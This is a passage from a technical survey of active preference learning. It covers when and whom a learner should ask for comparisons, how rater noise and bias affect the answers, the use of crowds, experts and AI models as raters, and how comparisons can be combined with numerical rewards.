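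Halving the smallest gap doubles the second limit on regret and quadruples the second limit on questions. No algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret can do much better on the number of questions. For any such algorithm, there is a problem with a gap of $\Delta = \sqrt{A/T}$ in which it must ask on the order of $A/\Delta^2$ questions, which is a fixed share of all the rounds.

The bound depends much less favourably on the number of options. With ten options, four features and a smallest gap of 0.1, $A^3d^2/\Delta^2$ is 1.6 million, whereas $A/\Delta^2$ is only 1,000. For an assistant with 100 emails to write, the theorem therefore guarantees only that it will ask at most 100 questions. The actual number could be far smaller, but Sekhari and colleagues don't test AURORA in experiments and leave a practical version to future work.

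AURORA also doesn't account for the price of a comparison or how much the choice matters. If two kinds of reply differ in value by 0.001, it will keep requesting comparisons long after the choice has stopped mattering, and if they are exactly equal it may never stop. A second theorem partly addresses this by allowing tiny differences in some situations, as long as those situations are rare.

### How a learner can surpass its expert

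For tasks with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step and call the combination AURORAE. The expert has their own policy and, when asked to compare two actions, prefers the one that would lead to more reward if the expert took over immediately afterwards. As before, the answers are noisy and become more reliable as the gap in reward grows.

This kind of question can teach the learner to act better than the expert does. Suppose an experienced traveller books the cheapest flight out of habit, arrives late and has to take whatever hotel room is left. If the learner asks about an earlier flight, the traveller may immediately see that the trip would be better. DAgger, a method that copies an expert's actions, would learn to book the cheapest flight, whereas AURORAE learns from the traveller's judgement and would book the earlier one.

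The regret bound reflects this difference. AURORAE's regret relative to the expert's performance is at most AURORA's bound times $H$, the number of steps, minus a term for how much the expert could improve. That term is the sum, over all the situations the learner reaches, of how much better the best action is than the expert's usual one, so it is zero for an expert who always takes the best action. Earlier methods with a similar guarantee needed to see both the expert's actions and the rewards.

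The improvement has limits. The expert judges each action as if they would also choose every later action, so they may undervalue an action that helps only when followed by better choices than their own. The expert must also predict the consequences of every action correctly on average, which is difficult in a long task. The upper bound on the number of questions also rises by a factor of $H$, because the learner may ask at every step.

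### One answer for a whole trajectory

Often a person can judge only the complete result, such as an itinerary or a conversation. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPL, an algorithm for comparisons of whole trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task.

PSPL keeps one posterior for the reward and another for how the environment responds to each action. In each episode, it draws two sets of values from these posteriors, finds the best policy for each set, and runs both policies once. A person says which of the two trajectories was better, and the learner updates its posteriors. After a fixed number of episodes, it outputs the policy that is best under the most probable values. The two draws lead to different policies mainly where the posteriors are still uncertain,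 so the person mostly compares policies that could each plausibly be the best.

The algorithm has no rule for when to ask, so it requests a comparison in every episode, even when both draws have produced nearly the same policy. It is also designed only to find a good final policy and doesn't count reward lost during learning, which makes it suitable for training but less so for an assistant already in use.

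For a given set of earlier data, the proven limit on the final policy's loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $K$ the number of comparisons. If attempts become twice as long, keeping this limit the same takes eight times as many comparisons. If the designer accepts a loss that grows in proportion to the length of the task, twice as many are enough.

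Long trajectories are harder to learn from, as a simple case shows. Suppose that at each step one of the two trajectories, chosen at random, takes the better action, all steps matter equally, and the rater makes no mistakes. With a single step, the preferred trajectory always contains the better action. With three steps, the better action at any given step is in the preferred trajectory 75% of the time. This falls to 59% with 21 steps and 54% with 101. A learner that credited every action in the preferred trajectory would need about five times as many comparisons to identify the better actions with 101 steps as with 21.

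PSPL reduces this loss by assuming that a trajectory's value is the sum of contributions from features of its steps. The learner can then apply what it learns about one action to similar actions elsewhere in the task. Asking about each step, as AURORAE does, would provide more answers per attempt, but someone would have to pay for them, and the expert would have to consider what might follow each step.

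In simulations of two small control tasks, PSPL ended with lower regret than two earlier algorithms. However, it started with 1,000 previously collected comparisons, while one of the other algorithms started with none.

### Choosing which pair to show

A robot can usually generate many pairs of trajectories, and some pairs make much better questions than others. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its passenger would like to merge. Any speed between 20 and 30 mph seems equally likely. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph could halve that range, but hardly any passenger could tell the difference.

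An older method, called volume removal, favours questions of this kind because it looks for pairs whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options always counts as one of its best choices. They propose choosing the pair with the greatest information gain instead:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{true preferences})\right]$$

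The first term is the entropy of the answer given the robot's current estimate of the person's preferences. The second is the entropy that would remain if those preferences were known exactly, and it measures how much the answer depends on chance. The best questions have answers that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. For two identical options, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero.

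The merging example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the passenger's dislike of a speed grows with the square of its distance from the ideal. Asking about 22 and 28 mph splits the range at 25, as the original question does, but makes the gap between the options 30 times as large. If β is 0.1 on this scale and the ideal speed is 27 mph, the passenger would choose correctly 52% of the time between 24.9 and 25.1, and 92% of the time between 22 and 28. The information gain is about 0.002 bits for the narrow pair and 0.61 bits for the wide one.

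Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each saw 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

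It also helps to use any evidence already available before asking for comparisons. In three other simulated tests, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as it would have from 20 to 35 without the demonstration. The demonstration gave it a rough estimate of the reward, so it could use the comparisons to refine the details.

### Stopping when information costs more than it brings

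Bıyık and colleagues then subtract the cost of each question from its information gain. The robot shows the pair with the highest net value and stops asking when that value is negative. A designer can assign a higher cost to pairs that take long to watch or are hard to interpret.

They prove that this is the best time to stop, because information has diminishing returns. On average, each answer reduces how much any other question can reveal, so if the best available question isn't worth asking now, no series of further questions will be either. This is consistent with the earlier result that two comparisons can be valuable when one is worthless, because that result was about value measured in reward. Even a vote that doesn't change the choice provides some information, so a single comparison can still be valuable to a learner that measures value in bits.

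The proof covers only lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance. If early answers determine which question comes next, a series can be worth asking even when its first question alone isn't. For example, a few questions that aren't worth asking on their own might reveal which of many features a user cares about, making all the later questions much more informative. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that choosing the most informative question at each step doesn't guarantee the best sequence.

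Measuring value in bits also creates a practical problem, because the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, even though bits, like the entropy of a policy, don't measure the stakes. In simulations, the stopping rule ended the questions near the point where the total information, minus the bits deducted for asking, was highest. Those tests didn't include a person's actual time or the reward the robot later earned.

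### Are near-ties worth asking about?

A comparison gives the most information about how much better one option is than another when the two are nearly tied, but people also make most of their mistakes there. Distinguishing options that are alike from options whose advantages balance resolves part of this conflict. Asking a user to compare two almost identical emails is useless, but asking them to choose between a short, blunt reply and a long, warm one can be very informative if the assistant can't predict the answer, and the user may find the choice easy.

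The difficulty remains when the user values both options almost equally. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a learner that must predict the preferred reply in every pair of a fixed collection. Standard methods ask about the pairs with the widest confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun point out that if an interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the learner can already predict the preferred reply, however wide the interval is. They instead ask about pairs whose intervals still include zero, which tend to be near-ties.

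The number of labels that their first algorithm needs depends mainly on the quantity

$$\rho^* = \min_{\text{allocation}}\;\max_{\text{pairs}}\;\frac{\text{variance of the estimated gap}}{(\text{true gap})^2}$$

The variance is for one label's worth of information, and an allocation divides the questions among the pairs. The hardest pair has the largest ratio, and the best allocation makes that ratio as small as possible. This guarantee improves when the pairs in a collection are easy to tell apart, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

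Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it differs from the main term in their upper bound by a factor of at most 2.8 if raters never prefer one reply over another more than about 95% of the time. If preferences can be as strong as 99.3%, the factor is 19.

The complete bound is much less practical than its main term. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase, and for ten features the formula for its length calls for more than a million labels. Zhao and Jun therefore also propose a simple greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

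$$\text{half-width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

They compare the greedy rule with the widest-interval rule in an artificial problem with $d$ unrelated pairs, in which one pair has a small gap ε and all the others have a gap of 1. The widest-interval rule spreads its questions evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule soon stops asking about the easy pairs and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, with 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

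Half of those 200 labels go to the single near-tie. This makes sense for a learner that has to get every pair right, because a mistake about a tiny gap counts as much as any other. But a learner that maximizes reward loses only ε per round from the same mistake. It should stop querying a near-tie once the possible loss is smaller than the cost of the labels needed to resolve it, as it would with ratings.

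### What close calls cost in people's time

A simulated study of assistive robots shows how much feedback it can take to measure small differences between settings precisely. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers devices such as exoskeletons, whose users must try each new setting before comparing it with the previous one. The learner doesn't know in advance what a setting will do to a particular person's body, so it learns how settings affect outcomes such as the effort of walking while also learning how much the person values those outcomes.

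To choose the next setting, the learner imagines the likely outcomes and answers for each candidate and updates both of its models accordingly. It then picks the setting that should most reduce its uncertainty about close calls. Park and Collins call this boundary lookahead. They compared it with random choice and with a version of information gain on 30 simulated users, and counted the comparisons needed to predict preferences with 10% error. The times assume two minutes per comparison:

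| How the learner chose settings | Comparisons needed | User's time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Boundary lookahead needed 545 fewer comparisons than random choice, a saving of 1,090 minutes. It still required nearly 14 hours of trials, far more than most people would tolerate. The test included many pairs with very small differences in reward. When Park and Collins counted only pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 comparisons, which would take less than two hours. Most of the remaining comparisons were therefore used to distinguish between settings that the user would value almost equally.

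Better predictions also didn't always lead to a better final setting. After 1,000 comparisons, boundary lookahead and information gain found about equally good settings when the learner could use the whole range. Boundary lookahead found better settings when new restrictions ruled out part of the range and the learner had to choose again without asking more questions. Its extra precision is therefore most useful if the device or its safety limits are likely to change. No real users have tried the method yet.

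Park and Collins also mention a 2023 method by Myers and colleagues that selects questions by how much the answers are expected to improve the robot's later actions. That criterion is closer to the value of information, measured in reward, and it would give a learner less reason to ask about near-ties just because they are close.

### Making the question easier to answer

A designer can also change the question to reduce noise from close comparisons, for example by letting people say that two choices are about equal. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, someone who faces an exact tie gives that answer 46% of the time at the model's default setting. A robot can learn from this answer that the gap between the choices is small, while a forced choice would have looked like a preference. In their simulations, the extra option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

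Another approach is to construct a pair with the right amount of contrast. In the merging example, the standard model implies that 10 and 40 mph would make an even better question than 22 and 28, because the gap is larger. But a passenger who dislikes both speeds might not answer so reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad et al., 2026) therefore uses a model in which people judge an option less accurately the further it is from their ideal. In this model, answers are unreliable when the options are either too similar or too different.

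The Info-Synth method calculates the best pair of options directly instead of searching through a list. It places the two options on opposite sides of its current estimate of the user's ideal, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and then adjusts the distance between them. With only one feature, the user answers most reliably when each option is as far from the midpoint as the user's true ideal is. If the model's noise parameter is 0.5, the user then chooses correctly 88% of the time, compared with 63% when the options are ten times closer together or ten times further apart. The learner should therefore bring the options closer together as it becomes more certain.

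In simulations, Info-Synth did about as well as an earlier method for constructing pairs when noise was low, and better when noise was higher. The experiments didn't test Info-Synth's assumption that people become unreliable when options are too different.

A comparison can also be hard to answer because it involves too many considerations at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that have already seen a few demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot first identifies which features the person neglected in the demonstrations. It then discards what it had inferred about those features, so that when it chooses questions by information gain, it favours questions about them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus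 on when answering.

In simulations, discarding the unreliable inferences improved the reward by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement in any test was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Participants found questions with explanations easier and less demanding, but they didn't significantly prefer them. The robot in this study always received the correct diagnosis, so the results don't show how well the method works when the diagnosis is wrong.

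Simulations revealed a drawback of the explanations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. Someone who compares two movements only by their distance from people gives the robot no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot widen the person's focus again as the neglected feature becomes clear, but they don't specify when.

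## What is a more competent expert worth?

The rules for asking so far assume a fixed rater, but a learner can often choose whom to ask. It might choose between a specialist who charges a dollar per answer and a crowd whose members charge ten cents. A fair price for the specialist depends on the kind of error the crowd makes, because the two parts of competence, deliberateness and knowledgeability, affect the value of an answer differently.

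### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it doesn't

An expert with lower deliberateness β makes more random slips. Near a tie, one comparison provides information of β²/4 about the gap, so halving β quadruples the number of answers needed for the same precision. To estimate a gap to within about 0.05, a learner needs 16 answers when β = 10 and 64 when β = 5.

Agnihotri and colleagues derive a milder rule for two options, in which the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/β. That looks too optimistic for careless raters. If β times the gap is 0.1 and the learner starts with no preference, their formula gives about 30 comparisons as enough to identify the better option with 95% confidence. But such a rater picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, so the majority of 30 answers would be right only about 61% of the time.

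Low knowledgeability works differently. Suppose two replies differ by one unit in a single feature, and their true gap is $g$. The rater believes that the gap is $g + e$, where the error $e$ has a typical size of 1/λ and stays the same from one answer to the next. After $n$ answers near a tie, a learner that knows β can estimate the true gap with a variance of about

$$\frac{4}{n\beta^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

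More answers shrink only the part that contains $n$. For β = 10 and λ = 10, the typical error of the estimate is:

| Number of answers | All from one rater | Each from a different rater |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0 |

The right-hand column assumes that the raters' mistaken beliefs are independent and so average out. With a single rater, the fixed error accounts for half of the remaining variance after $4\lambda^2/\beta^2$ answers, which is only four here but would be 400 for a rater with λ = 100.

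A learner with a prior can work out exactly where it will end up. If its uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of $s$ before it asks, endless answers from one rater reveal $g + e$ exactly and leave a variance of

$$\frac{s^2/\lambda^2}{s^2 + 1/\lambda^2}$$

With $s$ = 0.1 and λ = 10, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.07 and then stays there. The learner should also estimate the gap as half of what the answers imply. Replacing this rater with one who has a β of 50 and the same λ would bring the standard deviation to 0.07 sooner, but no lower.

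### One expert or many cheaper raters

Suppose the expert has β = 10 and λ = 50 and charges $1 per answer, while each member of a crowd has β = 5 and λ = 10 and charges 10 cents. The learner wants to estimate the gap between the two replies to within about 0.05. It needs 19 answers from the expert by the near-tie formula, for $19. If the crowd's errors are independent, it needs about 72 answers from 72 different people, for $7.20. The expert would have to charge 38 cents or less per answer to compete, even though each crowd member is half as deliberate and a fifth as knowledgeable.

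Suppose that half the variance of the crowd's fixed error is common to everyone. They might all overvalue polite phrases that this user finds tiresome, for example. A typical error of 0.07 then remains however many people the learner asks, so the crowd can't reach the target. If the true gap is 0.1, even an unlimited crowd would put the replies in the wrong order about 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the expert's 19 answers.

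The expert's worth depends on how much reward the mistake loses. Over 100 emails, an 8% risk of losing 0.1 per email reduces expected reward by 0.8, and a 2% risk reduces it by 0.2. The expert therefore saves about 0.6, or 0.03 for each of the 19 answers. If the gap were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the shared error would almost never reverse the order, and a large enough crowd would do just as well. The learner should therefore ask the expert only about close pairs.

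Combining both sources can be even cheaper. Thirty answers from this crowd and 14 from the expert reach the target for $17. The saving is small because the crowd's shared error limits how much its answers can contribute.

### Leniency and personal scales

Ratings contain the same fixed error, plus two of their own. A lenient rater scores every reply higher, and people differ in how much of the scale they use, so one person may report a gap of 0.05 where another reports the same gap as 0.2.

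How much leniency matters depends on who rates what. Suppose the ratings have random noise of 0.3, leniency varies between people by 0.2, and the learner buys 50 ratings of each reply. Leaving mistaken beliefs aside, the typical error of the estimated gap is:

| Who gives the ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 50 people, who each rate both replies | 0.06 |
| 100 people, who each rate one reply | 0.07 |
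| One person for the friendly reply, another for the formal one | 0.29 |

A rater's leniency cancels out of the difference between two replies' scores if the same person rates both. If each reply has its own rater, leniency adds a fixed error nearly three times as large as a gap of 0.1. A comparison avoids this error because one person judges both options. It also removes differences in how widely people spread their scores, because it records only which option the person preferred, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about the options.

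### Testing raters on questions with known answers

The most direct way to measure competence is to include questions whose answers the designer already knows. The log odds of a correct answer equal β times the gap, so the designer can estimate β by dividing the log odds by the known gap. The most useful test questions are those that the rater gets right about 92% of the time. Fifty of these give an estimate of β with an error of about 21%, compared with about 32% for 50 harder questions that the rater gets right 73% of the time.

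Accuracy alone doesn't show which part of competence is low. Two raters may both be right 80% of the time, but one makes random slips and the other has mistaken beliefs. If the designer asks each question twice, the rater who slips at random will give two different answers to 32% of them, while the mistaken one will never change an answer. In practice, though, people remember what they said. *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* objects to repeating questions because it costs too much and the errors aren't really independent. It instead models a user who answers only when quite sure.

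Without known answers to check against, a learner with a single rater can't detect the rater's mistaken beliefs. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), an early paper on learning from comparisons, acknowledges that the computer can check whether a user's preferences are consistent with one another, but not whether they are consistent with the user's goal.

### Why comparisons can't reveal β on their own

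A rater's comparisons depend only on the product of β and the gap in value between the options, so a learner that doubled its estimate of β and halved every value would predict the same answers.

With several raters who share the same values, the learner can at least find the ratios between their β values. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, propose giving every rater the same pair of options to compare. If one rater's log odds on that pair are 1 and another's are 2, the second β is twice the first, whatever the gap in value between the options. The researchers tested this on simulated raters with β of 0.01 and 1, and scaled the estimates so that the larger was always 1. They call the estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. But the scaling puts nearly all of the error on the careless rater, whose β was 0.01 and whose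 estimate was typically off by 0.25 or more.

Ratios are enough to decide how much weight to give each rater's answers, but not whether an answer is worth requesting. That depends on how much reward is at stake, so the learner also needs one quantity on the reward scale, such as a known gap, a numerical reward or a limit on the possible values.

The same paper shows how easy it is to get the scale wrong. In its simulated vaccine trial, medical tests serve as the raters, with β values of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory test. These give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% if the gap in value is 1. But the trial values a patient without symptoms at 8 and one with a fever at 0.5, and with that gap of 7.5, a β of 0.36 would make even the survey right 94% of the time.

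### What agreement between raters shows

When nobody knows the right answers, agreement can take their place, provided that the raters make independent errors. Let $q$ be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Two raters then agree on a share $A_{12} = (1 + q_1 q_2)/2$ of yes-or-no questions. With three raters, the learner can solve for each one:

$$q_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

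Suppose the first rater agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on 56%. The formula gives $q_1 = 0.8$, an accuracy of 90%. The second and third raters have accuracies of 80% and 60%. The learner has to assume that most raters do better than chance, because the three raters would agree equally often if all their answers were reversed.

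Shared errors can make this method rank an expert below less accurate raters. Suppose two raters are right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, and an independent expert is right 90% of the time. Each rater agrees with the expert on 66% of questions. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for both raters and 66% for the expert.

Statisticians have used agreement in this way since 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the true answers and the raters' error rates together. The method uses its current estimates of the error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be true, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats. This is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the values that make the raters' answers most probable.

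Agnihotri and colleagues also use maximum likelihood to estimate β from a set of old comparisons. Alternatively, they divide a constant by the entropy of the options that occur in the data, reasoning that a deliberate rater's data will concentrate on a few good options. This estimate depends on the constant the designer chooses and on which options the dataset happened to include. Their algorithm still did better with an estimated β than without the old comparisons. To combine several raters, the algorithm gives each one separate weights on the features. The higher a rater's λ, the more strongly it pulls that rater's weights towards the true weights. This method treats the raters' mistaken beliefs as independent, so an error shared by many raters would mislead it.

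### When distrust causes mistakes

An estimate of competence can also change the answers a learner gets. Akrour and colleagues describe competence by a threshold δ. When two options differ by more than δ, the user always picks the better one. Below δ, the chance of a correct choice falls linearly as the gap shrinks, reaching 50% at a tie. With δ = 0.25, a user facing a gap of 0.1 would choose correctly 70% of the time. Because δ is unknown, the learner treats all values up to a maximum as equally likely, and a higher maximum means less trust in the user.

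In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, the final result depended mainly on the user's true competence. But the same simulated user made more mistakes when the computer's estimate of that competence was too low. The computer then learned more slowly and kept showing poor solutions, which were close in value and therefore hard to compare. When it correctly rated a user as competent, it soon offered better solutions that were easier to compare. The experiments covered only estimates that were correct or too low, so they don't show what happens when the estimate is too high.

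### Choosing whom to ask

Competence can vary by topic as well as by person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave four simulated teachers different specialities, so that each had a high β for some pairs of robot clips and a low β for others. They then trained PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns behaviour from comparisons, on two simulated tasks. The table shows average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations:

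| Choice of teacher and question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, uncertain pairs | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best teacher, uncertain pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best teacher, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best teacher, both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best teacher more than tripled the reward on the walking task. On the pole-balancing task, results varied too much across the five runs to establish a difference. Favouring similar pairs was meant to avoid questions that span two specialities, which no teacher could answer well. The experiment gave the algorithm every teacher's β for every question, so it shows how much this knowledge could help but not how to get it.

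A teacher who always picks the better of two options reveals nothing about how much better it is, so the most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an algorithm that computes how much each teacher's answer would improve its estimates on average, then queries the teacher with the largest expected improvement.

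They tested it on restaurant recommendations with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, the algorithm's estimates were more accurate than those of one that always asked the most reliable teacher. It first asked reliable teachers, to learn the direction of each preference, and then less reliable ones, to learn its strength. The scale of the test favoured careless teachers, though. Two random restaurants typically differed in reward by about 30, so even a teacher with a β of 0.2 would almost never make a mistake.

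A learner sometimes needs to know how much better one option is than another. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a system recommends conferences to a student. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If application papers are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so even a perfectly reliable teacher who only ranked the types could never show the system which conference is better.

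In each round, the system either recommends a conference, without seeing how useful the paper was, or asks a professor to compare two types of paper. Asking carries no penalty but uses up the round. The researchers' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, simulates possible futures to decide whether to ask and which professor to choose. Across 20 versions of the problem, it earned more than learners that explored for a fixed period and then stopped asking. When it could choose only the timing of its questions and the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

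Active Teacher Selection could consult a professor with a β of 50, who is almost always right. The fixed learners always asked one with a β of 0.01, who would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. Some of Active Teacher Selection's gain over fixed exploration therefore comes from access to a better teacher, but the results don't show how much.

In the vaccine trial, the same algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. A policy that gave out vaccines at random and never tested earned slightly more reward during the trial, but learned nothing about which vaccine worked. Each test deducted only 0.006 to 0.31 from the reward, but it also used up a round in which the system could have treated someone, and a round was worth about 6 on average even with random treatment. Because a test uses up a round whichever expert answers it, choosing a less competent expert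 for the smaller deduction makes little sense.

### Weighing the answers of a crowd

Instead of choosing one person, a learner can listen to everyone and give more weight to those who prove reliable. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to trainers who label an agent's actions right or wrong. If a trainer is right with probability $C$, each label changes the log odds that an action is best by

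$$\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

The four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, which gives weights of 2.2, 1.4, 0.4 and −0.8. The negative weight means the learner should reverse the last trainer's answers. As long as it does so, that trainer is more useful than the one who is right 60% of the time.

The algorithm doesn't know these accuracies, so it estimates them during training. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each trainer's reliability, but it also uses the agent's rewards from the environment. Because these rewards don't come from the trainers, they could in principle reveal an error that all the trainers share.

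In a small version of Pac-Man, the researchers compared a learner that estimated the expert's reliability with one that always assumed 80% accuracy. When the true accuracy was 60%, 40% or 20%, the fixed assumption led to poor results, while the learner that estimated reliability did well in all three cases. The fixed assumption did best when the true accuracy was 80%, because it was correct from the start.

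The algorithm also chose which actions to ask about, favouring those whose merit was most uncertain. In a simulation of insulin dosing for three virtual patients, this increased the time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
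| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback. The trainers' errors were random, so the experiments didn't test whether the algorithm could cope with trainers who share a mistaken belief. The algorithm also didn't choose which trainer to consult, which would matter if the reliable ones charged more.

### People who steer the learner

All these methods treat a wrong answer as an error, but people sometimes give one on purpose. Someone who dislikes a particular fantasy film may still click "like" to get more fantasy recommendations. Colella, Daee and colleagues studied this with 21 participants in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020). Each participant could see a curve. An algorithm that couldn't see the curve tried to find its highest point by asking the participant for the height at one place after another.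 Participants could answer with any number.

Most of the participants' answers were far from the true height. The average distortion was about 20, on a scale where 100 was the largest the screen allowed. Yet the algorithm found higher points, and found them faster, with these answers than with the true heights. For example, if it was exploring near a minor peak, an exaggerated answer elsewhere could draw it towards the main one. Moderate distortion seemed to work best, and only two participants did worse than honest answers would have.

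Those participants had unusual advantages. They could see the whole curve and the algorithm's current estimates, and their goal matched the algorithm's objective. In a small pilot that didn't display the estimates, people were much less able to steer the algorithm. The study still shows a danger in testing raters on known answers, because such a test would mark the most helpful participants as incompetent.

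A learner that expects the teacher to steer it can gain even more. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) describes a teacher who knows which of two options is better and always answers "yes" to questions about that option and "no" to questions about the other. A learner that understands this plan needs only one answer, whereas an ordinary learner treats the answers as random successes and failures and so has to try both options several times. Since not everyone plans ahead, the paper's learner also estimates the probability that each answer was strategic. In simulations and a user study, learning improved both when the teacher planned and when the learner took this into account.

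People can also learn from the questions a system asks them. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, describe a car website that shows visitors two prices at a time. A visitor who sees only pairs of cheap cars may conclude that the site has classed them as a bargain hunter, and may choose answers that correct that impression. In one computed example, a simulated visitor could roughly infer the site's estimate of their preferences after five questions. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often real visitors reason this way.

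### AI models as raters

An AI model is an extreme case of a cheap rater. In Bansal and colleagues' study, an answer from GPT-3.5 cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person. A model can also be very consistent, which makes its random error small. But copies of the same model make the same systematic errors, so asking a thousand copies is no better than asking one rater a thousand times.

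In the example with the expert, suppose an AI rater with λ = 10 answers for free. The learner can ask it until it knows the rater's belief about the gap exactly. Even then, the learner needs 14 answers from the expert to reach the same precision, compared with 19 without the AI rater. An AI rater with λ = 20 would meet the target on its own.

Designers can remove some systematic errors if they know what form these take. Bansal and colleagues judged each pair of replies in both orders, which corrects for a bias towards the first reply but not for an unsuspected preference for longer replies.

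Another risk is that the AI rater learned from the same human preferences as the system it is judging. Its scores will then contain many of the same mistakes as the system's own estimates. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence of what the user wants, and an algorithm that treats the scores as the true reward will settle on the option the AI rater scores highest.

Correcting a systematic error can take far fewer expert answers than judging every pair from scratch. If the ten kinds of reply differ in four features, the AI rater's errors come from four wrong weights, however many pairs it judges. At 19 answers per weight, an expert could check all four with 76 answers, if the designer can construct pairs that differ in only one feature. Checking each of the 45 pairs separately to the same precision would take 855 answers. A small share of reliable checks was also enough to correct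 a flawed reward model in Wang's arithmetic experiment.

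## How can one learner use both comparisons and numerical rewards?

The developer of an email assistant may already have comparisons from earlier users, and each new user adds numerical rewards, such as a score for every draft. The assistant can use both if it has a model in which they depend on the same unknown quantities, even though a score and a comparison can't be averaged.

### Old comparisons as a starting point

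Agnihotri and colleagues designed warmPref-PS for this situation. The learner estimates θ, the unknown weights that turn an option's features into its value. It begins with a normal distribution over θ, then multiplies the probability of each possible θ by the probability that the rater would have given the old answers if that θ were true, to get its starting posterior. From then on it uses ordinary posterior sampling with numerical rewards and never asks for another comparison.

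This posterior has no simple formula, because the logistic curve for comparisons doesn't combine neatly with the normal curves for rewards and for the prior. The practical version of the algorithm therefore searches for the θ, and the rater's private version ϑ, that minimize the sum of three losses:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left(R_s - \langle a_s, \theta\rangle\right)^2$$

$$L_2 = \sum_{n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta g_n}\right)$$

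$$L_3 = \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \vartheta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}(\theta-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)$$

The first loss covers the live rewards and grows as the predicted value $\langle a_s, \theta\rangle$ gets further from $R_s$, the reward that the learner saw in round $s$. The second covers the old comparisons, where $g_n$ is the score of the rater's chosen option under ϑ minus the score of the rejected one. The third ties θ to both ϑ and the prior, which has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$.

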